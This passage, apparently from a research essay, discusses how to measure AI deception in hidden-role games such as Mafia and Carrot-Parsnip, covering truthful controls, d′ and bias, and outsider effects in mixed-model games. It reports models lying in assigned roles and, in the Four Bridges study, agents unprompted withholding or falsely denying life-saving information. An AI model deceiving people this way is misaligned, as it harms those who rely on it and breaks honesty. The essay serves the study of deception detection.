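Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, measured a similar share in self-introductions. Eight models each played 1,144 personas and wrote three introductions per persona. On average across seven features of the language, differences between personas accounted for 17 to 51 percent of the variation, depending on the model. The rest was variation among introductions by the same persona.

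Qwen3-4B had the highest share, but its introductions followed rigid templates, so a large share does not necessarily mean lifelike voices. MiniMax-M2-Her had the lowest share because two introductions by the same persona differed almost as much as introductions by different personas. In a game, players like MiniMax-M2-Her's personas would write varied messages without having recognisable voices.

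### How much personas change the voice

Evaluators often give copies of a model different personas to make them sound different. Roytburg and Ippolito's results suggest that this only partly works. Their agents posted on a simulated social network, each with a short biography and up to five old posts as its persona. Across the agents' 145,090 posts and comments, a classifier identified the underlying model with 92 percent accuracy, which fell only to 90 percent for personas it had not seen in training. It identified the persona with 33 percent accuracy, compared with 2.3 percent by chance.

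How accurately the personas can be told apart within one model's output is more relevant to same-model games. Accuracy ranged from 22.3 percent for Qwen to 50.8 percent for Gemma, at least nine times chance in every case.

Those personas differed in topic as well as style, however. One agent specialised in security audits, for example. Roytburg and Ippolito also tried to identify each agent from all of its posts together. They recovered the persona 73 percent of the time with word counts but only 22 percent with a style embedding. They recovered the model 80 percent of the time with word counts and 76 percent with the style embedding. Personas were thus identifiable mostly by subject matter, whereas the model was almost as easy to identify from style alone. They also did not keep each simulation's texts together when they tested the persona classifier, so the 33 percent may be too high.

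In Mafia, everybody discusses the same few events, so I would expect personas to be harder to tell apart than on a social network.

 

*LLMpedia* (2026) provides similar evidence. It had GPT-5-mini and Llama 3.3 70B write encyclopedia articles under different political personas. The personas changed the choice of content and much of the phrasing, but the use of function words remained similar across personas, with scores of 0.96 to 0.98. These scores call for some caution because a few very common words dominate the measure in any English text. Direct instructions about style may produce larger differences than a biography does.

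GPT-4o, the model in Kao and colleagues' games, seems especially uniform. Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026), in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, simulated nearly 4,000 conversations among about 1,200 personas based on an international survey of values. They randomly assigned each persona a communication style, making some more persuasive or more receptive than others. They labelled every utterance by its function in the conversation and compared how often each persona used each function.

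The GPT-4o personas had an average similarity of 0.86, higher than people had in a comparable set of discussions. Gemini 2.5 Flash was close to the human level and Gemma-4-E4B was more varied, at 0.63, so not all models are this uniform. Atif and colleagues measure what speakers do in a conversation, not their wording. The 0.86 also does not show whether a persona's own conversations are more alike than those of different personas, which is the comparison *Back in Style* makes.

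The model behind a voice can also affect how other agents respond to it. In Roytburg and Ippolito's two-model networks, an agent's model explained 10.2 percent of the variation in comments per post, and its persona explained 8.6 percent. With four models, the figures were 31.7 and 5.6 percent. The 5.6 percent for persona is close to what chance would produce, since 43 arbitrary labels would explain about 5 percent of the variation among 838 observations. Persona had no predictive value on held-out data. These results concern comments, not accusations, but they are a reason to check whether some models also attract more suspicion than others.

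### When a real difference is too small to identify anyone

Voices can differ on average and still be hard to recognise in a single message. A common measure of the average difference is d′ (d-prime), the gap between two groups' average scores divided by their typical spread. The ten-feature system in *PromptPrint* had the highest d′ of the six systems tested, at 0.95, yet it identified the right person only 24.9 percent of the time, compared with about 0.1 percent by chance. Patel and colleagues explain that people's styles are distinctive overall but vary from prompt to prompt.

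Their d′ is weak support for this explanation because the scores differ in the wrong direction. The system should score a known user's prompt higher than an outsider's, but the outsider's prompt scored higher in about 72 percent of comparisons. The formula for d′ ignored the sign of the difference, so the reversal still counted as separation. A likely cause of the reversal is that each outsider's score was the best match among some 800 profiles, while a known user's score came from one profile. The 24.9 percent came from a different output of the system.

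Suppose the true speaker's score averages 0.95 standard deviations above everyone else's (a d′ of 0.95), and all scores follow bell curves with the same spread. Picking the highest score then identifies the speaker 75 percent of the time with two candidates, but only 33 percent of the time with ten. An evaluator who reports d′ for speakers should therefore also give the accuracy and check which group scored higher.

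### How far the role changes the wording

The same problem affects role shift. In Milkowski and Weninger's Among Us games, for example, assertions of fact made up 1.7 percent of liars' utterances and 0.5 percent of honest players'. With nearly 35,000 utterances, the difference was statistically clear.

This clue would hardly help anyone find the liar, though, because in most games the liar would make no such assertion. If utterances are independent, the chance of making none in ten utterances is 0.983¹⁰, or 84 percent, for a liar and 0.995¹⁰, or 95 percent, for an honest player.

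In a game where one liar and four honest players each speak ten times, a detector could accuse someone who has made a factual assertion and guess at random if nobody has. It would name the liar about 28 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for random guessing. A player who has made an assertion is still slightly more likely to be honest than lying, because honest players outnumber the liar four to one.

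More text does help somewhat when the clue is more frequent. Cui and colleagues compared randomly chosen wolves and villagers using the intensifier score that depended on *tai*. The wolf scored higher 56 percent of the time with one turn from each player and 64 percent with three, counting ties as half. Some of the improvement may come from a change in the sample, since players with only one or two turns dropped out of the three-turn comparison.

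Most of the deception in the Among Us games was also of a kind that is hard to recognise from style. Milkowski and Weninger used Gemini, Google's language model, to sort deceptive utterances into types. It classified 91.2 percent as equivocation, meaning vague or noncommittal remarks that mislead without being plainly false, and only 2.2 percent as outright falsehoods. In one example of equivocation, a player admits to having been near a room but claims not to have seen much. An honest player who saw nothing might use the same words.

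The labels for factual assertions are unreliable. Milkowski and Weninger ran Gemini three times over all the utterances, and the three runs gave the same speech-act label in only 40.9 percent of cases. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that 98 percent of utterances were directives, such as suggestions about what to do next. If every run had labelled 98 percent as directives, all three would have agreed at least 94 percent of the time. The runs agreed more often on the type of deception, with all three giving the same label in 87.2 percent of cases. The gap of 1.2 percentage points in factual assertions is small compared with the disagreement over speech-act labels, so the role shift in these games could be larger or smaller than the published figures suggest.

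## Adding truthful controls

A change of wording affects the game only if a detector reacts to it. To find out whether it does, an evaluator has to see how the detector treats the same model when it is honest. Suppose the other players vote a model out in 20 percent of the games in which it lies. The meaning of that detection rate depends on how often they vote it out when it is honest. If they also do so in 20 percent of its honest games, lying has not made the model any easier to catch. If they do so in only 5 percent, lying has quadrupled its risk of being voted out. If they do so in 35 percent, the model seems more trustworthy when it lies.

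An evaluator can tell skilled deception from identical voices by measuring the false-accusation rate, which is how often the detector names an honest player in a comparable position. The evaluator can measure it in ordinary games, in games where the same model plays an honest role, or in games with no liar.

### Three sources of false-accusation rates

Every ordinary game already has honest players, so counting how often voters remove them needs no extra runs. Comparing that rate with how often voters remove the liar corrects for voters who accuse freely, since they will catch many liars but also remove many honest players. However, the two rates depend on each other when voters must remove someone. If voters in a five-player game remove the liar 20 percent of the time, they remove each of the four honest players 20 percent of the time on average. The false-accusation rate then adds no information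 beyond the detection rate and the chance rate. Honest players are also in a different position from the liar, since they may be under attack from the liar, hold a special role or, in a mixed-model game, run on a different model.

A closer match is the same model playing an honest role in the same seat. The evaluator keeps the player's name, persona, place in the speaking order and companions the same, but gives the lying role to someone else. In the simple model of suspicion, this cancels the speaker effect because the player has the same manner in both runs. The conversation will still go differently, and the honest player may never face the accusations that the liar faced.

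An evaluator could deal with that by pausing a game when somebody accuses the liar, then generating two replies to the same transcript, one from the liar's prompt and one from an honest player's. An early accusation is best because the transcript then contains fewer statements generated from the liar's prompt. None of the experiments below did this.

In a game with no liar, nobody is steering the vote, so any suspicion comes from how honest players normally behave. The voters need the option of removing nobody, or they will remove an innocent player every time. Among five honest copies of one model, with no personas and random seating, a compulsory vote would remove each copy in 20 percent of games by symmetry, whatever the model. With the option, evaluators can measure how often the group removes someone when every player is honest.

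### Carrot-Parsnip among copies

Carrot-Parsnip is a five-player game simple enough for small, cheap models to play. One player, the Parsnip, is the liar, and only that player knows it. The other four are Carrots. The players exchange messages for three rounds, in an order that changes each round, and then each votes for a player, possibly themselves. Anyone with three or more votes leaves. The Carrots win if the Parsnip leaves, and the Parsnip wins if a Carrot leaves or nobody does. There are no nights or special roles, so the Carrots can identify the Parsnip only from the conversation. A game among copies of GPT-4o mini takes about two minutes and costs two or three cents.

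In an early version of the game, the models tended to suspect whoever spoke last in the first round because that player had not said anything yet. A liar in that seat would have looked easy to catch, but truthful controls could have shown that an honest player there would draw just as much suspicion. The designer fixed the problem by forbidding players to draw conclusions about anyone who had not yet had a turn.

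The designer then ran 250 games with GPT-4o mini in every seat. The group removed the Parsnip in 63 games (25.2 percent), a Carrot in 166 and nobody in 21. Removing a random player in every game would catch the Parsnip 20 percent of the time on average, and the chance of catching it in 63 or more games would be about 2.6 percent. The designer concluded that GPT-4o mini has at least a weak ability to tell when its copies are lying, or is very bad at lying.

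The evidence is somewhat stronger than that calculation suggests, because the group could not have caught the Parsnip in the 21 games where nobody left. The Parsnip left in 27.5 percent of the 229 games where someone left. Random removal would catch the Parsnip at least that often only about 0.4 percent of the time.

On average, each Carrot left in 16.6 percent of the 250 games, so being the Parsnip raised a copy's risk of leaving by 8.6 percentage points. The designer read a sample of transcripts from several models and attributed most of the Parsnips' losses to a habit of casting suspicion on others too eagerly and without evidence.

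The next test was a tournament of 250 games between five models: GPT-4o mini, Grok 4.1 Fast, Llama 4 Maverick, Ministral 8B and Claude Haiku 3. In each game, one model played all four Carrots and one played the Parsnip. The designer reports that Grok was much better than the others at removing the Parsnip but no better at surviving as the Parsnip. The published table shows the opposite, with Grok winning 78 percent of its games as the Parsnip and 64 percent as the Carrots.

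The two columns are probably swapped. As printed, GPT-4o mini won 62 percent of its games as the Carrots, but it won only 25.2 percent in the longer run, which is close to the 26 percent in the other column. If the columns are swapped, Grok removed the Parsnip in 39 of its 50 games and the other models did so in 11 to 16 of theirs.

However, Grok may have succeeded simply by voting out the player who sounded different. In 40 of those 50 games, the Parsnip was the only player not running on Grok.

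### An honest player on a different model

To test this, the designer wrote a second version of the game in which all five players are Carrots and win by removing nobody. Four copies of Grok 4.1 Fast and one Claude Haiku 3 played 50 games of each version. In the ordinary version, Haiku was always the Parsnip. The designer told the players in the instructions that they had a 50 percent chance of being in either version.

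| Result | Haiku lying | Haiku honest |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku voted out | 23 | 5 |
| A Grok voted out | 2 | 0 |
| Nobody voted out | 24 | 44 |
| Not accounted for | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 50 | 50 |

The Groks removed Haiku in 46 percent of its games as the liar and 10 percent of its games as an honest player. The 36-point gap is more than four times its standard error, so the Groks were reacting to more than an unfamiliar voice.

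The other players were also reacting to Haiku's voice, or to something else about Haiku. All five removals in the all-honest games fell on Haiku. If each of the five players had been equally at risk, the probability of that would be 1 in 3,125. The extra suspicion a player draws by running on a different model is the outsider effect, and it is a problem for the design of any mixed-model game. The honest games give an idea of its size here, which the 46 percent figure alone could not.

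The experiment covers only one pair of models, and Haiku 3 is an old and fairly weak one. The two versions also have different winning conditions. If the Carrots remove nobody, they lose the ordinary game but win the all-honest one. Haiku knew which version it was in only when it was the Parsnip, so the two Haikus differed in what they knew as well as in their role. One game is missing from each set of results, so the true rates could be anywhere from 46 to 48 percent and from 10 to 12 percent.

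For same-model evaluations, the biggest gap is that the designer never ran a game with five honest copies of GPT-4o mini. Nobody knows how often they would have convicted one of themselves if they could also choose to remove nobody. Without that rate, it is hard to say how much of the 25.2 percent in the first test came from lying.

### Separating accuracy from caution

Subtracting one rate from the other gives a rough idea of how well a detector distinguishes liars from honest players, but the difference also depends on how readily the detector accuses anyone. Wright, Berry and Bird (2013), in *Deceptively simple*, recommend two measures from signal detection theory that keep these apart. The first is d′, the measure used earlier for speakers, which can also be calculated from two rates:

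d′ = *z*(detection rate) − *z*(false-accusation rate)

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve. It is 0 for 50 percent, about −1 for 16 percent and about +1 for 84 percent. For Grok's votes against Haiku, *z*(46%) is −0.10 and *z*(10%) is −1.28, so d′ is 1.18. A detector that cannot tell liars from honest players has a d′ of 0.

The second measure is bias, usually written *C*:

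*C* = −½ × [*z*(detection rate) + *z*(false-accusation rate)]

*C* is zero when the detector is as likely to miss a liar as to accuse an honest player, positive when a miss is more likely, and negative when a false accusation is more likely. Wright and colleagues describe the signs the other way round, but their data fit the formula because their judges called slightly more than half of all statements lies and had a negative average *C*. Grok's *C* is 0.69, which indicates a fairly strong tendency not to vote Haiku out.

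Grok had good reason to be cautious. Before anyone spoke, an all-honest game was five times as likely as any particular player being the Parsnip. Voting a player out therefore improved the Carrots' chances only if the conversation was more than five times as likely with that player as the Parsnip as it was in an all-honest game. With the same d′ and no bias, Grok would have removed Haiku in about 72 percent of the lying games and 28 percent of the honest ones. Differences in the rules and the players' caution can thus move the detection rate from 46 to 72 percent without any change in Haiku's lying.

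| Detector and speaker | Names a liar | Names an honest player | d′ | *C* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Groks judging Haiku | 46% | 10% | 1.18 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o mini judging its copies | 25.2% | 16.6% | 0.30 | 0.82 |
| People judging people | 47% | 39% | 0.20 | 0.18 |

The last row uses the averages for human judges from *Accuracy of deception judgments*. The high *C* for GPT-4o mini mostly results from the rules, because a group that can remove only one player in five has to spare the other four. Applying the same formula to the rates at which the outside reader named liars and honest players gives a d′ of roughly 0.4 for the GPT-4o Mafia games and 0.6 for the human ones.

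A d′ from 50 games of each kind is imprecise. If the games are independent, the standard error for Grok and Haiku is about 0.3, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 1.8. Rates of 0 or 100 percent are also a problem, because their *z* is infinite. A common fix is to add half a success and half a failure to each set of games before calculating the rates.

Many studies instead report overall accuracy, which is a poor substitute because it depends on how common liars are, as with the role classifiers. Levine calculates it in *Deception and Deception Detection* by weighting the accuracy on truths and on lies by the share of each. Human judges score 54 percent when half the statements are lies. If only one in five were a lie, they would score 58 percent without being any better at spotting lies.

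Bias matters more because it varies so much between detectors. In *Is It the Judge, the Sender, or Just the Individual Message?*, differences between human judges explained 12 percent of the variation in whether they called a statement a lie, but less than 0.01 percent of the variation in whether they were right. If language models differ in the same way, replacing one detector with another could greatly change a detection rate just because the new one makes accusations more often.

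### Speakers who seem honest whatever they say

The speaker effect is an old problem in research on human lying, where Levine calls it "sender honest demeanor". In 2011, Levine and colleagues traced it to a combination of 11 behaviours and impressions, and found that it has little to do with whether a person is honest. Bond and DePaulo's 2008 meta-analysis found that the speaker mattered more than the judge. Law and colleagues found the same, even when judges heard the statements in a foreign language and understood less of the content.

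The remedy is to compare each speaker's lies with the same speaker's truths. Wright and colleagues did this with 51 adults in groups of five or six. Participants first answered ten questions about their opinions, such as whether to ban smoking in public places. On each turn, one person drew a card with a topic and an instruction to lie or tell the truth, then spoke for about 20 seconds. The others marked the statement as true or false. Each person gave 10 or 20 statements, half of them lies. The most credible speaker and the most accurate judge won £50 prizes.

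Wright and colleagues calculated a d′ and a *C* for each speaker as well as each judge. A speaker's d′ is high if listeners can tell that person's lies and truths apart, so a good liar has a low d′. A speaker's *C* measures how believable the person is overall. Someone who always seems honest has a high *C* but may still have a high d′ if their lies are slightly less convincing than their truths.

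The average speaker had a d′ of 0.27, with a standard deviation of 0.51. Much of that spread may be luck, because a person who made 10 statements to four listeners received only 20 judgments of lies and 20 of truths. Samples that small would produce a standard deviation of about 0.4 even if everyone lied equally well. A few dozen games are therefore weak evidence for ranking models by how well they lie.

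Some small tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Carrot-Parsnip show how important it is to have truthful statements from the same speaker for comparison. As the Parsnip, Sonnet survived all ten games against four Groks. The designer then changed the rules so that the Parsnip won only if the group voted out a Carrot, an innocent player, and a game with no removal was a draw. Under these rules, Sonnet won all ten games against Grok and nine of ten against Ministral 8B, with one draw. If the group had chosen at random in the 19 games where it removed a player, Sonnet would have had only a 1.4 percent chance of surviving them all.

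The weaker models clearly found Sonnet less suspicious than one another. The designer took this as a sign of skilled deception, which may be right, but they might have trusted an honest Sonnet just as much. A clear and confident writer could attract the least suspicion whatever its role. Ten games with Sonnet as a Carrot and one of the Groks as the Parsnip would have given some idea of whether this was happening. In games among copies of Sonnet, the Parsnip won five, lost three and drew one. Nine games are too few to conclude much, but they do suggest that copies are harder to fool.

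### Suspicion from one round to the next

Votes come only at the end of a discussion, so they reveal little about when suspicion arises. *WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025) has players rate every public statement instead. Its Werewolf games have four villagers, two werewolves, a seer (another name for the detective) and a doctor, who can protect one player each night. After each statement, the speaker privately records whether it was deceptive, and the others rate it from 0 (full trust) to 1 (certain deception). A running score combines the ratings, with 70 percent of the weight on the newest one.

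Over 100 games, average suspicion of werewolves rose from about 52 percent in the early rounds to 62 percent at the end, while suspicion of villagers and the doctor stayed at around 44 to 46 percent. If suspicion of these honest players had also risen by ten points, the most likely explanation would have been that everybody grew more suspicious of everybody.

Other figures in the paper contradict this pattern. A table of averages by role puts the doctor at 60.8 percent, the seer at 55.1, werewolves at 53.3 and villagers at 47.9, so the most trusted role in one set of results is the least trusted in the other. The table covers 324 statements, whereas the main text gives 7,320 and the workshop abstract by Agarwal and colleagues gives 7,230. At the stated average of 32.4 statements per game, 324 statements would come from ten games, not 100. Agarwal and colleagues do not say which model or models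 played, so it is unclear whether all the agents in a game ran on the same one.

If the table is right, a role can look suspicious without lying. Players suspected the doctor more after a failed protection (62.1 percent) than after a successful one (54.3 percent), and suspected the seer less after the seer revealed a result (48.5 percent, down from 57.2). Seers and doctors have secrets, as werewolves do, but they are on the honest side, which makes them a useful control alongside ordinary villagers. A detector that flags seers as often as werewolves is probably responding to secrecy.

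WOLF also gives a reason not to rely on players' own reports to decide who was truthful. Villagers labelled 107 of their own 150 statements deceptive, nearly the same proportion as werewolves (56 of 74). A truthful control based on these labels would have excluded most of the villagers' statements. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that villagers were admitting to hedging and cautious omissions.

### When nobody believes an honest warning

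A detector can also wrongly classify honest players as deceptive. In *Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026), four agents must each choose one of four rooms. Three contain food and one is a "death room". An agent scores 2 points for having a food room to itself, 1 for sharing it with one other agent and 0 for sharing it with more. It loses 1 point in the death room. One agent, the informed agent, knows which room is the death room. The others do not know that anyone has this information, and the informed agent is not instructed to lie.

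Casey and colleagues ran 392 games with eight recent models, using four different models in each game. They classed the informed agent as deceptive in 73 percent of games, counting silence about the danger as well as active misdirection. The rate ranged from 6 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra to 100 percent for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6.

The other agents did almost as badly when the informed agent openly identified the death room as when it did not. At least one of them entered the room in 81 percent of the games where it was openly identified and in 95 percent of the rest. Anyone who judged the informed agent's honesty by whether another agent entered the room would usually mistake an honest agent for a deceptive one.

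Part of the reason is the scoring, which rewards agents for spreading out. If all four choose different rooms and the informed agent avoids the death room, one of the others must enter it. Even if the three uninformed agents chose at random, at least one would enter it 58 percent of the time. The death rate would therefore be high even without any discussion, just as a Mafia vote has a chance rate.

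The other part is disbelief. In the games with an honest informed agent, 237 agents received a warning and about half of them openly questioned it. Of the agents that questioned the warning, 44 percent entered the death room, compared with 21 percent of those that did not. Casey and colleagues did not assign agents to be sceptical, so some of that difference may come from which models tend to doubt.

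The comparison between honest and deceptive games has a similar weakness. GPT-5.6 Terra accounts for 38 of the 43 games in which the informed agent openly identified the death room, and three of the eight models were never honest. Most of the honest games therefore show how others responded to Terra. A truthful control would need each model to play both honestly and deceptively.

A smaller experiment in the same paper comes closer to that. Casey and colleagues made one model, Qwen3.6-27B, more honest in two ways, by adjusting its internal activations while it ran and by training it further. The adjusted model was honest in 92 percent of games at the strongest setting, and the trained one was honest in 94 percent. Both typically gave three warnings a game, but only 4 percent of the other agents questioned the adjusted model, while 37 percent questioned the trained one. No agent entered the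 death room in the adjusted model's games, but at least one did in 22 percent of the trained model's.

The adjusted model gave longer warnings and the trained one wrote terse single lines, which may be why agents trusted one more than the other. Two versions of the same model can come across differently even when they are telling the same truth. An evaluator who assumed that all honest players draw the same suspicion would have been wrong by 33 percentage points here.

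### What to tell the players

Players in an ordinary hidden-role game know that somebody is lying. If the evaluator tells players in an all-honest game the same thing, they will look for a liar who does not exist, and the false-accusation rate will partly measure their obedience. If the evaluator tells them that everyone is honest, they will have no reason to suspect anyone, and the rate will be close to zero. Neither version of the all-honest game is a fair comparison with games that have a liar.

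Carrot-Parsnip has a good solution, which is to give honest players the same instructions whether or not the game has a liar. Those instructions include the true probability that a liar is present and the option of naming nobody. The liar will inevitably know more than the honest players do. To keep that difference small, the evaluator can add games in which another player is the liar, so that the model under test is sometimes honest in a game that has one.

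Small changes to these instructions can have large effects. Levine argues that just asking people about honesty brings deception to mind, and that without such a cue they detect almost no lies as they hear them. Casey and colleagues found a strong effect in models when they added one sentence to the uninformed agents' prompt, saying that one of the agents knew which room was the death room. They also changed the informed agent's prompt to say that the others knew one agent had this information.

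Deception then fell sharply in six of the eight models, from 100 to 18 percent for Claude Opus 5 and from 90 percent to zero for GPT-5.6 Sol. Honest warnings also began to work. The share of honest games in which another agent entered the death room fell from 88 percent to 0.4 percent (1 game in 229), although more models were now contributing honest games. The remaining deception was more blatant. Casey and colleagues classed the informed agent's behaviour as an outright false statement in one of the original games and 42 of the new ones, nearly always because the agent denied having the information when asked.

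A warning that a liar may be present can therefore change both how players lie and how readily others believe them. An evaluator who adds all-honest games to an existing test should also rerun the games with a liar under the new instructions, because the old detection rate came from players who were certain that a liar was present.

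## Mixing models without making the liar the odd one out

An evaluator has to seat a model with other models to find out whether its lies work on anyone but its own copies. Mixing models also makes the players' voices differ for reasons unrelated to their roles. But if the liar is the only player on a different model, the others may vote it out because it sounds unfamiliar, and the evaluator will count that as a failed lie. In *Carrot-Parsnip*, for example, four Groks sometimes voted out a Claude Haiku that had an honest role.

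### What an outsider effect does to the results

The two-player game from the simple model of suspicion gives an idea of how large this mistake can be. As before, the noise is 1 and lying adds a role shift of 0.5. Now suppose that one player runs on a different model from the other player and the detector, and that this adds an outsider effect of 1 to its suspicion score. If the other player is honest, the chance that the detector picks the outsider is

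P(outsider picked) = Φ( (*o* + *r*) / √2 )

where *o* is the outsider effect and *r* is the outsider's role shift. For an honest outsider, *r* is zero and the formula gives Φ(1/√2), or 76 percent. For a lying one, it gives Φ(1.5/√2), or 86 percent.

| How often the detector picks the player under test | Among its own copies | As an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 50% | 76% |
| Lying | 64% | 86% |
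| Difference | 14 points | 10 points |
| d′ | 0.35 | 0.35 |

The detector picks the outsider nearly as often when the outsider is honest as when it lies, so a detection rate of 86 percent doesn't show that the model lies clumsily. Only the difference between the honest and lying rows reflects lying. Even that difference is a little misleading in percentage points, because it shrinks as the rates approach 100 percent. The model lies equally well in both columns, and d′ is the same in both.

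An honest outsider also protects any liar among the other players. When the outsider is honest and another player is lying, the detector still picks the outsider 64 percent of the time, and the liar escapes.

Testing for shared tells also requires the honest outsider. A liar whose copies share its tell should stand out among other models, but so would an honest copy that reacted to an accusation in the same way. An evaluator who ran only the lying version would conclude that the other models had detected the lie, when they had only reacted to a mannerism.

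### Mini-Mafia with ten models

Costa and Vicente published the win counts for all 140 of their Mini-Mafia combinations, so their 14,000 games are a good place to look for these effects. In each combination, one model played two of the three active roles, and either another model or the same one played the third. Five models took turns playing the two roles, and all ten took turns playing the third. Since any of the three roles could be the third, that makes 3 × 5 × 10 = 150 combinations, but this counts each of the five same-model combinations three times, so only 140 are distinct.

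Costa and Vicente model the mafioso's chance of winning, *p*, as logit(*p*) = *v* × (*m* − *d*), where *m* is the mafioso's skill, *d* is the detective's skill and *v* is the villager's sensitivity. They set the scale so that the average *m* is 0 and the average *v* is 1. If an average mafioso faces an average villager and a detective with a *d* of 0.6, logit(*p*) is −0.6 and *p* is 1/(1 + e^0.6), or 35 percent, which happens to be the mafia's win rate over all 14,000 games. A villager twice as sensitive would lower *p* to 23 percent.

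To test the formula, they repeatedly fitted it to 112 combinations and predicted the other 28. The average squared error was 0.0073, 76.6 percent below their baseline's 0.0312. A typical prediction missed by about 8.5 percentage points, of which luck over 100 games would explain about 4. They describe the baseline as a flat guess of 50 percent, but that guess would have an average squared error of about 0.052 on their published counts. Guessing the overall average of 35 percent would give 0.031, so the formula probably beat a better baseline than the one they describe.

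The win counts are also a strong reason to mix models. The table gives the mafioso's wins out of 100 for the five models that also played as pairs.

| Mafioso | Against its own copies | Against Grok 3 Mini | Against Mistral 7B | Average over all five pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 30 | 20 | 51 | 40 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 37 | 7 | 45 | 25 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 35 | 7 | 49 | 28 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 8 | 8 | 59 | 35 |
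| Mistral 7B | 54 | 2 | 54 | 27 |

A ranking of the five models based only on same-model games would mostly reflect how well they detect lies. Mistral looks like the best liar in those games because Mistral villagers vote almost at random, and Grok looks like by far the worst because Grok villagers are very hard to fool. Grok won 59 games against the Mistral pair, more than any of the other nine models.

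However, the mafioso is the odd one out in every mixed-model game in this table, because the detective and the villager share a model. Mistral won only 2 games against Grok, but we can't tell from the counts how much weak lies and an unfamiliar voice each contributed to that result.

In one printed game, at least, having an unfamiliar voice did not hurt the mafioso. Mistral played the mafioso, and GPT-5 Mini played both the detective and the villager. When the detective openly accused the mafioso, Mistral responded by describing a dream about a red rose and a moonlit grave. The villager found this odd but still voted against the detective.

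### Adding a term for a shared model

A voter may also go easier on a liar that runs on the voter's own model. Costa and Vicente's formula has no term for this, but it is simple to add one:

logit(*p*) = *v* × (*m* − *d*) + *s* × *L*

Here *L* is 1 if the liar and the voter share a model and 0 otherwise, and *s* is the size of the advantage. In the example above, an *s* of 0.2 would raise the mafioso's chance of winning from 35 to 40 percent.

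The existing games allow a rough test. The five models give 20 pairings of a liar with a detective on a different model. For each pairing, Costa and Vicente ran 100 games with the voter on the liar's model and 100 with the voter on the detective's. Adding up their counts, the mafia won 664 of 2,000 games (33.2 percent) when the voter shared the liar's model and 613 of 2,000 (30.7 percent) when it shared the detective's. The gap of 2.5 points is just under two standard errors.

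The original formula could produce such a gap even if *s* were zero. Each model votes equally often in both sets of games, but *v* multiplies *d*, so a good detective has the most effect when the voter is sensitive. Grok is strong in both roles and Mistral is weak in both. Giving the detective and the voter the same model therefore pairs the best detectives with the most sensitive voters, which lowers the mafia's win rate.

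The meaning of *s* would also be ambiguous. When the liar and the voter share a model in these games, the detective runs on a different one, so the same result could come from the voter trusting an agent on its own model or distrusting one on another model. To separate the two, an evaluator would need games with three different models, plus a second term for a voter who shares the detective's model. Games with three different models make up 720 of the 1,000 possible combinations but none of the 140 that Costa and Vicente ran.

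An evaluator could still fit *s* to the present data by treating games where the liar and the detective share a model as neutral. But the estimate would depend heavily on the formula being right, and its typical error of 8.5 points is more than three times the gap. The data make a very large advantage unlikely but are not enough to establish a small one.

Names and speaking order had effects of a similar size or larger. Speaking last helped the mafioso nearly as much as it helped the detective, but it didn't help villagers. A mafioso who spoke last won 41.5 percent of the time, 6 points above the overall rate. Any mixed-model game should therefore randomise the speaking order, as Mini-Mafia does, since one model speaking last too often could easily hide an effect of 2.5 points or create a false one.

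### Whether models recognise one another

An outsider effect is more plausible if models can tell when they are talking to a different model. The evidence on this is mixed.

In *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2025) had models name the family behind a piece of text, choosing from GPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral. Many models identified their own family more than 90 percent of the time, but this may partly reflect a habit of naming their own family. On maths problems, the GPT models had an F1 score of 0.37 for recognising GPT. Two of the nine models tested were GPT models, so a judge that always answered "GPT" would score about 0.36. Claude models probably could recognise families to some extent, since they scored about 0.4 for both Claude and GPT in a check with shuffled options.

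In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) found a stronger form of the same tendency. Ten models were asked which of the ten had written a text, and they were right about 10 or 11 percent of the time, when guessing would give 10 percent. For 500-word texts, they named a GPT or Claude model 97.7 percent of the time, though those models had written only 40 percent of the texts.

Those texts were static, and conversation seems to make recognition easier. In *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents*, Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues (2026) had a model talk to either another copy of itself or a different model imitating it. When Gemini 3.1 Pro was the imitator, Claude Opus 4.6 identified its partner correctly 40 percent of the time after one turn and 90 percent after three or more. With the roles reversed, Gemini's accuracy rose from 20 percent to between 70 and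 80 percent. Weak judges did not improve this way. Ministral 8B, for instance, remained easy for Gemini to fool however long they talked.

One reason may be that models' voices become more distinct as a conversation goes on. In *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026), a simple classifier identified the model behind an answer with 59 percent accuracy on the second turn and 85 percent on the fourth. A Mafia game with several rounds of discussion gives players at least that much conversation to judge from. But Mitropolsky and colleagues told their judges to look for an impostor of this kind, and the judges often asked directly about identity and style, while players in a hidden-role game have other things to discuss.

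### Hiding the models' names

Models may not act on differences in style, even when those differences are measurable. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) ran a game called Exclusion, in which 9 to 25 agents from several model families repeatedly voted on which of them to remove. No agent had a secret role or any reason to favour its own family. The researchers looked for groups of agents that tended to agree, then measured how closely these groups matched the model families, from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect match).

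When the agents could not see one another's model families, the match between their groups and their model families was between 0.02 and 0.08. When they could, it rose to between 0.55 and 0.76. False labels had nearly as strong an effect, and the groups then mostly followed the labels instead of the real models. Messages from a model's own family were slightly more predictable to it than others, but without labels this hardly affected which agents it agreed with.

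This is encouraging for mixed-model games, because an evaluator can hide the labels. But it doesn't rule out an outsider effect, since the agents were fairly small open-weight models and none of them was looking for a liar. A player who has to find one may pay more attention to an unfamiliar style.

Labels can also change how much a model trusts what others tell it. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) tested twelve models on questions after showing them seven peers who all gave the same wrong answer. The models adopted that answer 13.3 percent of the time when the peers had no labels, and 6.9 percent of the time when labels identified the peers as GPT models, a different family from their own. A meaningless label, "Group Green", lowered the rate further, to 4.2 percent. Asking the models to reason first removed most of these effects.

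A truthful outsider could even do harm. Across the different kinds of label, models adopted a wrong answer from their own group 16.7 percent of the time. This rose to 21.4 percent when one peer from the other group gave the right answer. If something similar happens in Mafia, an honest detective labeled as an outsider could make the villagers more likely to believe the liar.

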